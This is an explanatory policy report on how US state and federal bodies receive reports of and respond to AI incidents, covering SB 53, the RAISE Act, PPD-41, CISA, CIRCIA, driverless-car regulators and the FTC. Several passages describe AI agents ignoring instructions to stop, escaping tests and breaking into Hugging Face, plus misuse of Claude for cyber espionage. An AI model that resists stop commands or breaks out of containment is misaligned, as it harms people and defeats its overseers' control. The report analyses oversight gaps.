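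This looks like loss of control causing death, so the developer must report it to Cal OES by 19 December. The duty under SB 53 does not depend on where people died. If the same agent is still running in other hospitals, more patients may be in imminent danger, and the developer must also tell an appropriate authority by 7 p.m. on Saturday. The police in Ohio would be an obvious choice. They could investigate and warn other hospitals, but they would most likely have to ask the developer to stop the model that night. If the developer has already stopped every copy of the agent and the danger has passed, the 24-hour rule no longer applies.

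Cal OES could alert the federal government, which might not hear from the developer because no federal rule guarantees a report. It is less clear that Cal OES could send the report to Ohio, because "appropriate state agencies" may mean only California's agencies.

Now suppose the developer finds out on Friday 8 January 2027. It must still report to Cal OES, and if its model is available in New York, it must also report to DIGIT by 7 p.m. on Monday 11 January. DIGIT may share reports with "other governmental entities", which seems broad enough to include Ohio's, but it does not have to. It would also need a secure way to share them. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes using a platform that financial regulators already have.

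If the deaths happened differently, the developer might not have to tell anyone. Suppose a man in Ohio poisons three people with a chemical that the model taught him to make. Even if the chat logs proved the model's role, the developer would probably not have to report the deaths to either state, because nobody has lost control of the model and three deaths is far below the 50 that a catastrophic risk involves.

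### Federal attempts to override state laws

In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, but Congress can override, or "preempt", state laws. Several proposals in 2026 would have done so.

The draft Great American AI Act, released on 4 June, would have stopped states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Federal law would instead have required large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported opposition from unions, consumer advocates and House Democrats. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption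 of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

On 23 July Representative Obernolte, one of the draft's two sponsors, introduced the FRONTIER Act. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that the act would set national standards for incident reporting and independent audits, with requirements that vary by developer size. The act would create the general federal reporting duty that is now missing, but like the CAISI bill it will lapse unless this Congress passes it.

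Senators were working on a separate bill in September. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) cites a Reuters report that the bill would override state AI laws and let the government block the release of models it judged unsafe, subject to challenge in federal court. The negotiators had not yet published a text and were still discussing how much power the government should have.

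Supporters of a national standard want to avoid having different rules in each state. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) observes that New York has added another state standard, with a deadline very different from California's. During an incident, a developer's staff would rather fix the problem than work out which states to notify. A federal office could also bring in classified expertise and act nationwide, which neither Cal OES nor DIGIT can do.

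The argument against overriding state laws is that only the states impose general reporting duties. If Congress overrode those duties before a federal one took effect, developers could again decide for themselves whom to tell about an incident. AEI supports mandatory transparency, arguing that AI changes too fast for more prescriptive rules and that disclosure holds developers to their safety commitments.

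Differences between state incident-reporting rules are so far a weak reason for federal law to override those rules. California and New York use nearly the same definitions and require the same few facts, so one report sent within 72 hours could satisfy both. A single federal recipient for reports would still be an improvement, provided Congress made reporting to it compulsory before removing the state duties.

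California and New York can each designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document that is at least as strict as their own reporting rules, and a developer can then choose to follow it instead. If the Super Intelligence Force published strict enough guidance and a state designated it, a developer that opted in could face state penalties for ignoring it, even though the guidance was voluntary at the federal level. New York would still require a copy of each report the developer sent to the federal government, but California would not.

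## Who responds in the US to a cyberattack carried out with AI?

The FBI investigates a major cyberattack and CISA helps the victims, whether or not the attackers used AI. The US government is probably better prepared for this than for any other sudden AI incident, because a written plan has divided the work among its agencies since 2016. But the plan deals with attackers and victims. A developer whose model did the hacking may be neither, and the plan gives it no particular role.

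### The FBI, CISA and the intelligence agencies

President Obama divided up the work in Presidential Policy Directive 41 (PPD-41), the White House's *United States Cyber Incident Coordination* (2016). Three agencies each lead a part of the response:

- The FBI leads the investigation. Its agents collect evidence, look for further victims, work out who was responsible and try to disrupt the attack.
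- The Department of Homeland Security leads on helping victims, through a centre that has since become part of CISA. Its staff give technical help and look for other organisations with the same weakness.
- The Office of the Director of National Intelligence leads on intelligence support. It brings together what the agencies know about the threat and identifies what they are missing.

The FBI is formally in charge of working out who was responsible (attribution), though some of the best evidence may come from intelligence agencies such as the NSA.

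The first agency to hear of an incident must quickly tell the others, so a developer that calls the FBI shouldn't need to call CISA as well. If the developer calls CAISI, whose testers it already knows, CAISI should pass the news on.

The agencies can form a Cyber Unified Coordination Group for a "significant" incident, meaning one likely to cause demonstrable harm to national security, the economy, public health or a few other national interests. Senior White House committees can order a group, any two of the agencies that regularly take part can request one, and an attack on the most critical infrastructure triggers one automatically. The group may include private companies, so a developer could join. But each agency keeps control of its own people, and the group has no legal powers beyond those its members already hold.

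PPD-41 defines a cyber incident as any event on a computer network that jeopardises systems or data. The event doesn't have to be intended by a human, so the definition can include one caused by a model acting on its own. It can also include a software flaw that nobody has exploited. If a chatbot teaches someone to make a poison, that isn't a cyber incident, even if many people die, because it doesn't jeopardise systems or data.

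The directive gives less guidance on who should warn other potential victims. Federal responders generally leave that to the affected company, which makes sense when a retailer has lost its customers' data. But in an attack carried out through a hosted model, the developer may be the only company that can see all the targets.

Anthropic detected such an attack in September 2025. Its report *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how a group that the company believed was sponsored by the Chinese state used its model Claude against about 30 organisations. Over roughly ten days, Anthropic banned the accounts, notified affected organisations and shared what it knew with the authorities. This response worked, but it depended on Anthropic noticing the campaign and choosing to report it.

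PPD-41 still seems to be in force, though perhaps not for long. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Trump EO Aims to Streamline Critical Infrastructure Resilience* noted that an earlier Trump order left it out of a review of emergency policies. But in December 2025, PYMNTS's *White House Prepares Overhaul of U.S. Cyber Rules* reported that the administration was preparing to rewrite the rules for responding to major breaches. A Nextgov story excerpted in Briefly's *Trump admin to revisit bedrock cyber policies as it implements new strategy* named PPD-41 among the policies the administration would re-examine. The White House published its new cyber strategy in March 2026 but does not appear to have published a replacement for PPD-41.

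In a major attack, officials would have to decide whether the Super Intelligence Force or a coordination group was running the response. The Force's chair, Jay Clayton, also runs the office that leads on intelligence under PPD-41, but CISA has no seat on the Force. Experts interviewed for *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) thought that without CISA, the Force could have trouble working with the operators of critical infrastructure. PPD-41 would at least guarantee CISA a place in the coordination group.

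### What CISA can order

CISA can give orders to federal civilian agencies through binding operational directives and, for urgent threats, emergency directives. One recent binding directive makes agencies replace network devices that are no longer supported. President Trump's order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), gave CISA 30 days to release directives that would speed up the defence of civilian systems. A week later, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *New CISA directive will reshape how agencies prioritize cyber risks, official says* that a forthcoming directive would have agencies plan first for the most devastating attacks.

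CISA's directives do not cover military and intelligence systems, which the June order left to the secretary of war and the Committee on National Security Systems. A separate memorandum that month, which the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) summarises, set up another committee to help assess how secure national security systems are.

CISA mostly has to persuade private companies to act. It can publish a warning, recommend a fix or offer to send a team, but a hospital or power company can decline. It has a narrow power to subpoena internet providers for the identity of a vulnerable system's owner so that it can warn them. It has no general power to make an AI developer hand over chat logs, suspend a customer or switch off a model.

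The FBI is in a stronger position because it can work with prosecutors to obtain subpoenas and search warrants. If criminals used a frontier model to shut down a hospital's computers, CISA could help the hospital recover while the FBI compelled the developer to produce the criminals' account records. But a warrant for records doesn't oblige the developer to stop the model. In the first hours, the developer would have to decide for itself whether to suspend a few accounts or cut off access more widely.

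The June order also told the attorney general to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. The law firm Alston & Bird points out that the order created no new criminal authority, since it relies on existing laws against computer fraud, identity fraud and wire fraud. The FBI followed in September with a new cyber strategy that addresses hackers' use of AI. Starks (2026), in *FBI officials say AI is bolstering adversaries*, reports that the bureau wants organisations to install security updates continuously, according to risk, rather than in quarterly batches. This advice, like CISA's, is optional.

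### CIRCIA and the missing duty to report

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) is meant to give CISA a steadier supply of information. Covered companies will have to report a serious cyber incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing it has happened, and a ransom payment within 24 hours.

These duties begin only when CISA's final rule takes effect. CISA proposed the rule in April 2024 and missed the legal deadline of October 2025 to finish it. It sent a final version to the White House for review on 1 October 2026, and the review was still pending on 10 November, according to Mascellino (2026), in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*. A rule this large normally can't take effect until at least 60 days after publication, so companies are unlikely to have to report to CISA under CIRCIA before January 2027. For now, Mascellino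 writes, only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA.

Nobody outside government can yet be sure which companies the final rule will cover. The law firm Wiley's *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules* (2026) notes that the draft isn't public and that CISA may have changed the proposal a great deal or very little. Many commenters wanted the proposal to have a narrower scope. CISA held town halls in June to hear more views, and *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead* (Fein, Skeath and Leslie, 2026) treats the town halls as possible clues to the final text.

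The 2024 proposal would cover companies that operate in one of the 16 sectors the government classes as critical infrastructure and are too big to count as small businesses in their industry. It would also cover some smaller companies, such as those that supply certain IT services to the federal government. Information technology is one of the 16 sectors, although AI is not, so the proposal would very probably cover a company the size of OpenAI or Anthropic.

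That still wouldn't make it report every attack in which someone used its model. CIRCIA requires a company to report incidents that it experiences itself, such as a serious loss of data or a disruption to its own services. When a customer uses a model to attack a hospital, the developer's systems may be working perfectly. If the final rule resembles the proposal, the duties would probably fall like this:

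| What happens | Who would have to report to CISA |
| --- | --- |
| Criminals use a hosted model to shut down a large hospital's computers | The hospital, but not the developer |
| Hackers break into a large developer's servers and copy sensitive files | The developer |
| A developer's model escapes from a test and breaks into another company | The other company, if the rule covers it. The developer's duty is doubtful |

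In the hospital case, CISA would hear from the hospital, whose staff could describe the damage but might not know that the attackers used AI, or which company's. The developer could have the attackers' instructions on file but no duty to report them. CIRCIA will let CISA subpoena a covered company that fails to make a required report, but that won't help if the developer wasn't required to report anything.

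CISA updated its voluntary reporting form on 9 November. The new version has more detailed questions about whether an incident involved malware, hacking, an insider or social engineering (tricking people into giving access), and uses standard terms for the attackers' behaviour. Mascellino reports that the agency hopes to spot connections between incidents that would otherwise look separate. This could help when one model is attacking many organisations at once, but only if enough victims fill in the form.

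Americans for Responsible Innovation, a non-profit group, wants the government to make AI its own critical infrastructure sector, with CISA in charge of the sector's cybersecurity. The group's definition covers models, their weights, data centres and chips. Johnson (2026), in *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*, explains that companies in such a sector can get free government help, including incident response and threat intelligence. Matt Hayden, a former homeland security official, told Johnson that he expected frontier models to be covered eventually, in a new sector or an existing one, but predicted that agencies would fight over which of them should lead.

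A new sector would make it clearer whom a developer should call. It wouldn't by itself close the gap in CIRCIA, because the developer in the hospital case still wouldn't have suffered an incident. To close it, Congress or CISA would have to add a duty to report serious misuse of a company's product. The threshold would need to be high, because developers routinely catch people trying to misuse their models, and CISA could do little with a report on each attempt.

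### Sharing information voluntarily

Until CIRCIA takes effect, much depends on whether companies are willing to share what they know. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 encourages this by protecting them from lawsuits, including antitrust claims, when they share signs of a cyber threat with the government or each other. (This law, often called CISA 2015, is separate from the agency CISA.) For example, if Anthropic noticed a group of hackers, the law would make it safer to tell OpenAI what to look for.

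The law is due to expire again on 11 December 2026, according to *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (Starks, 2026). It expired at the end of September 2025, and Congress has since extended it for short periods, with gaps between some of them. The House version of the annual defence bill would renew it for ten years, but the Senate version would not. Thirty-five business groups asked Congress to adopt the ten-year renewal, arguing that AI shortens the time between the discovery of a weakness and an attack.

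Renewal has broad support in both parties. The main obstacle is Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible committee and wants an amendment to stop officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. He objects to the agency's past work on disinformation. Trump's cyber officials have asked for a straightforward extension.

A lapse wouldn't immediately end information sharing. Michael Daniel, who leads an alliance of companies that exchange cyber threat intelligence, told Roll Call that he hadn't seen "too much change" over the past year (*Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026). He thought the uncertainty may have discouraged organisations from starting to share or sharing more. That could matter more for AI than for ordinary cybersecurity, where companies have exchanged warnings for decades and know whom they trust.

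Daniel also thinks the law needs updating. He said its definitions could arguably cover much of what AI companies need to share, but it would be better to add threats such as distillation attacks, in which someone trains a model on another model's answers without permission. A developer's lawyers would prefer not to argue about definitions during an incident.

### The AI-ISAC and the clearinghouse

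Many industries have an information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC), where companies exchange warnings about cyber threats. The government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended creating an AI-ISAC to share AI-related warnings between critical infrastructure sectors, such as banking and water. Homeland Security would lead it, working with CAISI and the national cyber director's office.

Almost a year after the plan, and after the June order, the Center for Cybersecurity Policy still described the AI-ISAC as a recommendation. It saw the order's AI cybersecurity clearinghouse as a similar idea, but the clearinghouse has a different leader and a narrower task. The Treasury runs it, in consultation with the national cyber director, the NSA and CISA. Its job is to coordinate the search for software flaws, check that they are real, decide which are most urgent and help distribute the fixes.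 AI companies and infrastructure operators take part voluntarily.

The order set a deadline of early July for forming the clearinghouse. The White House announced the clearinghouse in mid-July, according to a CNN story in Egypt Independent, *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* (2026). The clearinghouse therefore exists, at least formally, but its launch doesn't settle the questions the Center for Cybersecurity Policy raised in June about who would join, what members would have to do, who would govern it and what procedures it would follow.

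The clearinghouse should be most useful before an attack, when somebody has found a flaw and there is still time to fix it. It is less suited to reports that criminals are currently using a model, since they may be exploiting flaws that are already well known. The AI-ISAC would suit those reports better. Without it, the developer's best option is to call the FBI or CISA directly.

### CISA's playbook and its staff

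In 2024, CISA ran two tabletop exercises on AI incidents with companies and other agencies, in which participants talked through an imaginary attack. In January 2025, it published an AI cybersecurity playbook that explains what information companies can usefully share about an incident and how CISA will handle it. The playbook is voluntary and focuses more on attacks against AI systems than on attacks by them. The AI Action Plan later called for changes to CISA's general response playbooks for federal agencies, so that the people handling a breach would also consult their agency's AI officials.

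It is unclear whether CISA still has enough people to follow its playbooks. About a third of its staff, roughly 1,000 people, left in 2025. Daniel told Roll Call that the agency had since been sending out fewer alerts because of lower "staffing and dollars". Geller (2026) reported in September, in *CISA is on the verge of filling hundreds of critical vacancies*, that the agency was close to a large round of hiring, although new recruits will need time to get to know the companies they are supposed to help.

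These losses matter more for CISA than they would for a regulator, which can still send a company a binding order when it has few staff. CISA's main contribution in an emergency is skilled people who answer the phone, understand the problem and know whom else to warn.

### The PHP emergency

Much of this work happens outside government. Security researchers used OpenAI and Google models to audit PHP, a programming language that an estimated 70% of websites use. They found two critical flaws and reported them to the project that maintains PHP. The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026) reports that the project released emergency fixes on 21 October 2026.

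Word had leaked early, and many people feared that attackers using AI would strike before website owners could install the fixes. According to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026), the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026) reported that by 26 October attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had left vulnerable. There were no reports of mass attacks.

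The researchers, the PHP project and the website owners took the most important steps, and none of them needed a federal order to do so. CISA could require federal civilian agencies to install the fixes by a deadline, but it could only urge everyone else to install them, including the hospitals and small local utilities that the June order singles out as needing help.

This was also the kind of problem Trump had ordered the clearinghouse to handle. It could confirm that a flaw was real, tell operators of critical infrastructure which systems to fix first and help them get the fix, but it couldn't make website owners install one. It would have to work quietly, because each additional person who knows about an unfixed flaw makes a leak more likely.

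The outcome was encouraging, but other emergencies could test the system harder. In this one, the people who found the flaws wanted to fix them, and the fix was ready within hours or days of the alarm. If criminals had found the flaws first, the FBI and CISA might have learned of them only from the victims.

### The agent breaches of summer 2026

The division of labour suited that summer's breaches by AI agents less well, because the agents were models that their own developers were testing. In the most serious breach, the July break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI and Hugging Face took the decisive steps themselves.

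The break-in fitted PPD-41's definition of a cyber incident, so the FBI could still have investigated and CISA could have offered Hugging Face technical help. It is less clear whether the incident was "significant" enough for a coordination group. CIRCIA's reporting duties weren't in force for either company.

No federal penalty was known to have followed by September, and it isn't clear what one would have been for. The main federal hacking law applies to someone who intentionally gets into a computer without authorisation. Prosecutors can't charge a model, and OpenAI's staff had apparently not meant theirs to attack Hugging Face. The June order doesn't change this, because it directs prosecutors to enforce existing laws against people who use AI to break in illegally. Prosecutors can readily charge a criminal who uses an agent to attack a hospital, but a developer that loses control of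 its agent may not have committed a hacking offence.

In a milder case, Anthropic's model sent incomplete visa applications to the State Department. Under PPD-41, an affected federal agency is responsible for managing the effects on its own operations. The Super Intelligence Force responded by demanding immediate disclosure.

In both cases the developer also decided when it was safe to resume its own testing. PPD-41 assigns people to catch an attacker and to help a victim recover, but it assigns no one to check that a developer has fixed its controls before running the model again.

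## When can a US sector regulator stop an AI product at once?

A regulator can stop an AI product at once if the product needs a permit that the regulator can suspend, or if a statute gives the regulator emergency powers over that kind of product. Driverless cars, medical devices and aircraft are each subject to at least one of these powers. The regulator can often also decide when the product may return, unlike in the summer's agent breaches.

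Regulators can act quickly when permits and reporting rules are in place before an incident. For example, a company needs permits from California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) before it can run driverless taxis in the state, so the DMV already knows who runs the cars and where. The company must report crashes without being asked, and if something goes wrong, the DMV can suspend a permit without first going to court. A frontier developer needs no permit to release a model, so officials can't stop the model by suspending one.

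The federal road safety agency, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), is in a weaker position than the DMV because it doesn't approve cars before they go on sale. Manufacturers certify that their own cars meet federal standards, and NHTSA looks for defects afterwards. This helps to explain why the state DMV acted first when a driverless car dragged a woman along a San Francisco street in 2023.

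### The Cruise case

At about 9:30 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a woman in a crosswalk, throwing her into the path of a car owned by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The human driver drove off. The Cruise car braked hard but ran over her before stopping. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the car's software misclassified the collision as a side impact and made the car pull over. The car dragged her about 20 feet, reaching 7 miles per hour.

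Cruise later said that more than 100 of its employees knew about the dragging before the company met officials on 3 October. Some of those employees gave the briefings. They planned to play the full video and let it "speak for itself", assuming that officials would ask about what they saw, so nobody mentioned the dragging aloud. Quinn Emanuel, the law firm that investigated for Cruise, found that connection problems had hampered the video in all but one of that day's first meetings, InsideEVs reports. The firm called Cruise's approach to disclosure "passive, nontransparent" (Fortune, 2024).

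NHTSA and the California DMV received different evidence. The U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* reports that the part of the video showing the dragging failed to play for NHTSA. Cruise sent NHTSA the full video later that day but left the dragging out of its written crash report. The California DMV (2023) said in its suspension order that the footage it had seen ended at the car's first stop. The DMV learned of the later movement from another government agency, asked Cruise for the rest of the video and received it on 13 October.

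On 24 October 2023, California's DMV immediately suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and commercial service. *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) cites four legal provisions, covering both the danger from the cars and Cruise's failure to be open about it. Cruise could still test cars with a safety driver. It could also demand a hearing, but the suspension would stay in force in the meantime. On 26 October, Cruise paused its whole driverless fleet.

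The DMV suspended Cruise's autonomous vehicles 22 days after the crash, but only 11 days after receiving the full video. It had learned through a conversation between two agencies what Cruise hadn't told it. San Francisco's *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles* (2023), issued the day of the suspension, noted that the DMV and the California Public Utilities Commission have overlapping authority over driverless cars. The DMV didn't need to wait for the commission.

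The other formal steps came later:

| Date | Who acted | Power | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 24 October 2023 | California DMV | Permit suspension | Driverless cars off California's roads |
| 2 November 2023 | Cruise, reporting to NHTSA | Voluntary recall | Software fix for 950 vehicles |
| 2024 | California Public Utilities Commission | Settlement of a case about disclosure | $112,500 |
| 26 September 2024 | NHTSA | Civil penalty for incomplete crash reports | $1.5 million and regular reporting |
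| November 2024 | Federal prosecutors | Criminal charge of providing a false record | $500,000 fine and a three-year deferred prosecution agreement |

Cruise issued the recall without an order from NHTSA. It had already parked the cars when it filed the paperwork, and it promised to install the fix before returning them to service. Cruise estimated that the fault could lead to a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles.

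The penalties were for what Cruise told officials or failed to tell them, not for the crash itself. NHTSA's *Consent Order* records that Cruise's second report, on 11 October, also omitted the dragging, which first appeared in a report on 3 November. Cruise had to give NHTSA regular reports on its operations, software updates and known traffic violations for at least two years. With the payment to the utilities commission, reported in Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash*, the three payments total about $2.1 million. The suspension surely hurt Cruise more than the payments did, because the company needed permits to carry passengers.

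### How quickly the main powers work

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates aircraft. Their emergency powers are closer to the DMV's than to NHTSA's.

| Power | Legal test | Speed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| California DMV: suspend or restrict a permit at once | The cars pose an "imminent hazard", or another listed ground applies | Immediate |
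| NHTSA: crash reports | Automated driving was on at the time or in the 30 seconds before, and the crash was serious | Five days after the company hears of the crash |
| NHTSA: vehicle recall | A defect poses an unreasonable risk to safety | Days if the company agrees, often months or years if it doesn't |
| FDA: stop and recall a device | The device would probably cause serious harm or death | Immediate order to stop distribution and use, with a recall possible after a chance for a hearing |
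| FAA: emergency order | An emergency in air safety requires immediate action | Immediate, with or without notice |

California tightened its rules on autonomous vehicles in April 2026. The DMV can now limit a company's fleet size, locations, speed or operation in bad weather, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). This lets it deal with a narrow danger without shutting down the whole service. Local emergency officials can also declare an area off limits, and the company must direct its cars to leave or avoid it within two minutes.

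Under the new text, the California DMV must normally give 30 days' notice of a suspension. It can skip the notice if it finds an imminent hazard, if the company has misrepresented safety information, or if the driving system is under an open federal recall. The company can request a hearing, which must take place within 21 days. At the hearing, the burden is on the company, which knows the most about the software, to show why the suspension should end. A possible drawback of the recall ground is that a company that files a recall gives the DMV a new reason to suspend its cars.

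NHTSA first ordered companies to report crashes in 2021. Under its *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), serious crashes include those in which somebody dies or goes to hospital, or in which any vehicle hits a pedestrian or cyclist. An unverified news report is enough to start the five-day reporting deadline, so a company can't wait to finish its own investigation before reporting. The deadline for the worst crashes used to be one day (Mayer Brown, 2025). The maximum fine is $27,874 per violation per day, up to about $139 million for a related series.

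The order covers only companies that NHTSA has served with it, and it leaves out near misses. In May, NHTSA rejected requests to add near misses because reporting them would increase the burden on companies (*Agency Information Collection Activities*, 2026). NHTSA plans to turn the order into a permanent rule.

If a manufacturer resists a recall, NHTSA has to investigate, publish an initial decision and hear the company's case before it can issue a final order. The company can then challenge the order in court. NHTSA has no general power to take a fleet off the road at once during this process.

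The FDA can move faster under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. It can order a manufacturer to stop distributing a device and to tell hospitals and doctors to stop using it. The company can then have a hearing within ten days, after which the FDA can add a recall to the order. It seldom needs to, because manufacturers usually recall dangerous devices themselves. But the FDA may learn of a problem late, because manufacturers generally have 30 days to report a death or serious injury that their device may have caused, or five working days if urgent action is needed to prevent substantial harm.

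A regulator can act fast when it knows exactly which products share a part, as in aviation. On 5 January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 MAX 9 in flight. The FAA grounded 171 similar aircraft the next day, long before investigators had established the cause. Companies have some protection against a mistaken emergency order. If the FAA suspends an airline's certificate in an emergency, the airline has 48 hours to challenge the finding that an emergency exists, and the National Transportation Safety Board must rule on the challenge within five days.

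### Waymo in November 2026

California used its new powers against Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company. On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into a closed construction zone on a freeway south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. On 11 November, the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from all California freeways. *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the cars could still use ordinary streets.

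The order applied only in California, but Waymo stopped using freeways in its other markets too, according to Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Federal recalls followed, as they had with Cruise. Sinkewicz (2026), in *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*, reported two by 21 November, one over closed freeway lanes and one over manual traffic control. The freeway recall covered 4,488 vehicles and had no final fix yet, according to Hale (2026), in *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet*.

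Waymo said the construction-zone incidents had caused no collisions or injuries. If so, NHTSA's order wouldn't have required crash reports about them. The DMV could still act six days after the first incident, because it can do so when cars pose an imminent hazard, even if nobody has been hurt. California's reporting rules for frontier developers, by contrast, mostly apply after a model has caused harm.

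Stopping the cars has proved easier than checking that a fix works. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that the DMV had already imposed restrictions after similar incidents on 18 May. Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 cars in June and prepared a software update, according to Miller's *Waymo recalls nearly 4,000 robotaxis after cars enter freeway work zones* (2026). Five months later its cars were driving into construction zones again. International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026) reports that NHTSA is also investigating whether another Waymo update stopped its cars from illegally passing school buses. A regulator would probably find it even harder to check a fix to a frontier model, which has many more uses than a self-driving car.

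### The same model in a car, a hospital and a bank

Suppose a robotaxi company uses a frontier model to interpret unusual road scenes, a medical software company uses the same model to read scans, and a bank uses it to approve payments. The model runs on its developer's servers. The developer updates it, and the new version sometimes ignores instructions to stop.

The DMV could suspend the robotaxi company's permit, and the FDA could order the medical software company to stop distributing its scan reader. Federal banking regulators could order the bank to stop using the model for payments. But none of these orders would require the developer to undo the update, so the model would keep running for its other customers, such as a power company that had the same problem.

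A regulator's statute determines whether it could act against the developer directly, and NHTSA has perhaps the clearest argument that it could. Its crash-reporting order treats driving software and its components as motor vehicle equipment, and anyone who develops such equipment as a manufacturer. If the model helped to control the car, NHTSA could try to serve the order on the developer as a manufacturer. It could also seek a recall, but only of the model's use in vehicles. The DMV's suspension power applies to the company that holds the permit.

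The FDA would have more difficulty, because whether a product is a medical device depends on its intended use. A company that sells software that reads medical scans clearly intends a medical use, but a developer that offers a general-purpose model and makes no medical claims for it probably doesn't. In 2016, Congress also excluded purely administrative hospital software, such as billing and scheduling tools, from the FDA's authority over devices.

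The Bank Service Company Act lets banking regulators examine certain services that an outside company performs for a bank as if the bank were doing the work itself. Lawyers could dispute whether a particular use of a model counts as such a service, but the act gives regulators a way to question the developer. It wouldn't let them withdraw the model from hospitals or cars. The FTC isn't confined to one industry, but it usually has to investigate and go through legal proceedings before it can stop a product.

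In practice, the developer might well undo the update as soon as a large customer complained. The case would be harder if the developer disputed that the model was at fault. The evidence would be split between agencies, because the robotaxi company would report a crash to NHTSA, while the medical software company might have weeks to report an injury to the FDA. No general rule requires the regulators to compare their reports, so the developer might be the only one who could see that the failures had a common cause.

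Unlike an order to the developer, sector powers still work if the model's weights are public, because the regulator can stop the car or medical device without recalling the model. But they apply only to products in regulated industries. The Hugging Face break-in involved no car, medical device or aircraft, so none of these regulators had a product to stop.

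## How fast can the FTC and state attorneys general act?

The FTC and state attorneys general (the states' chief legal officers) can in principle act within days by asking a judge for an emergency order against a company. None of them is known to have obtained one against a frontier developer. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the FTC took 95 days to send OpenAI its first known formal demand for documents.

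The FTC isn't limited to a particular kind of product, as the regulators of cars and medical devices are. State attorneys general enforce consumer laws that mostly resemble the FTC's. But both must show that a developer has treated consumers unlawfully, and releasing a dangerous model isn't automatically unlawful.

### What makes a practice deceptive or unfair

Section 5 of the FTC Act bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. Under a policy statement the FTC issued in 1983, a practice is deceptive if it meets two conditions:

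- A claim or omission is likely to mislead consumers who are acting reasonably.
- It is material, meaning that it would probably affect what they buy or do.

Congress wrote the test for an unfair practice into the FTC Act in 1994. The practice must cause, or be likely to cause, substantial injury to consumers that they cannot reasonably avoid, and benefits to consumers or competition must not outweigh that injury.

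In the earlier example, an AI agent ignores instructions to stop and shuts down hospital machines, killing three patients. If the developer had advertised that the agent always stops on command, while its own tests showed otherwise, the FTC would have a strong deception case and wouldn't need to prove that the developer meant to mislead anyone.

If the developer had made no such promise, the FTC would have to argue unfairness. The deaths are a substantial injury that the patients couldn't have avoided, so the dispute would be over whether the benefits outweigh the injury. The developer would point to everything the model does for its other customers, and the FTC would reply that releasing it with a known fault benefits hardly anyone. If nobody had known about the fault, the FTC would struggle to say which practice was unfair.

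The Hugging Face break-in is a harder case because OpenAI was testing its models rather than selling them, and the immediate victim was another company. The closest precedent may be *FTC v. Wyndham* (2015), in which a federal appeals court accepted that a hotel chain's poor data security could be an unfair practice after hackers stole guests' details. The FTC could argue that failing to contain a model is similar, but it would need to show substantial injury to consumers.

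### Section 6(b) and the companion chatbots

Section 6(b) of the FTC Act lets the FTC order companies to answer written questions even if it doesn't suspect them of breaking the law. In September 2025 it sent such orders to Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI about chatbots that act as companions (FTC, 2025). The commissioners approved the orders 3–0. Commissioner Holyoak, who had pushed for the study, was troubled by signs that employees had warned their companies they were doing too little to protect young users.

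The FTC asked how the companies test for harm before and after release, how they enforce age limits, how they make money from keeping users engaged, and what they do with personal information from conversations. It doesn't appear to have published any results by early December 2026, almost 15 months later. Studies like this are often slow. In January 2024, the FTC ordered five companies to describe their AI partnerships within 45 days, and it published a staff report a year later.

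After an incident, a 6(b) order could help the FTC find out whether other developers have the same weakness. For example, the FTC could have asked every frontier developer how it isolates models during hacking tests. Forty-five days would be soon enough to learn how common the problem was, but too long to wait if another model was about to escape. A 6(b) order also can't stop a product.

### From demand to consent order

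When the FTC suspects a particular company, it can send a civil investigative demand, a kind of subpoena for documents, written answers or testimony. The company can ask the FTC to narrow or cancel the demand. If the company refuses, the FTC has to ask a federal court to enforce the demand.

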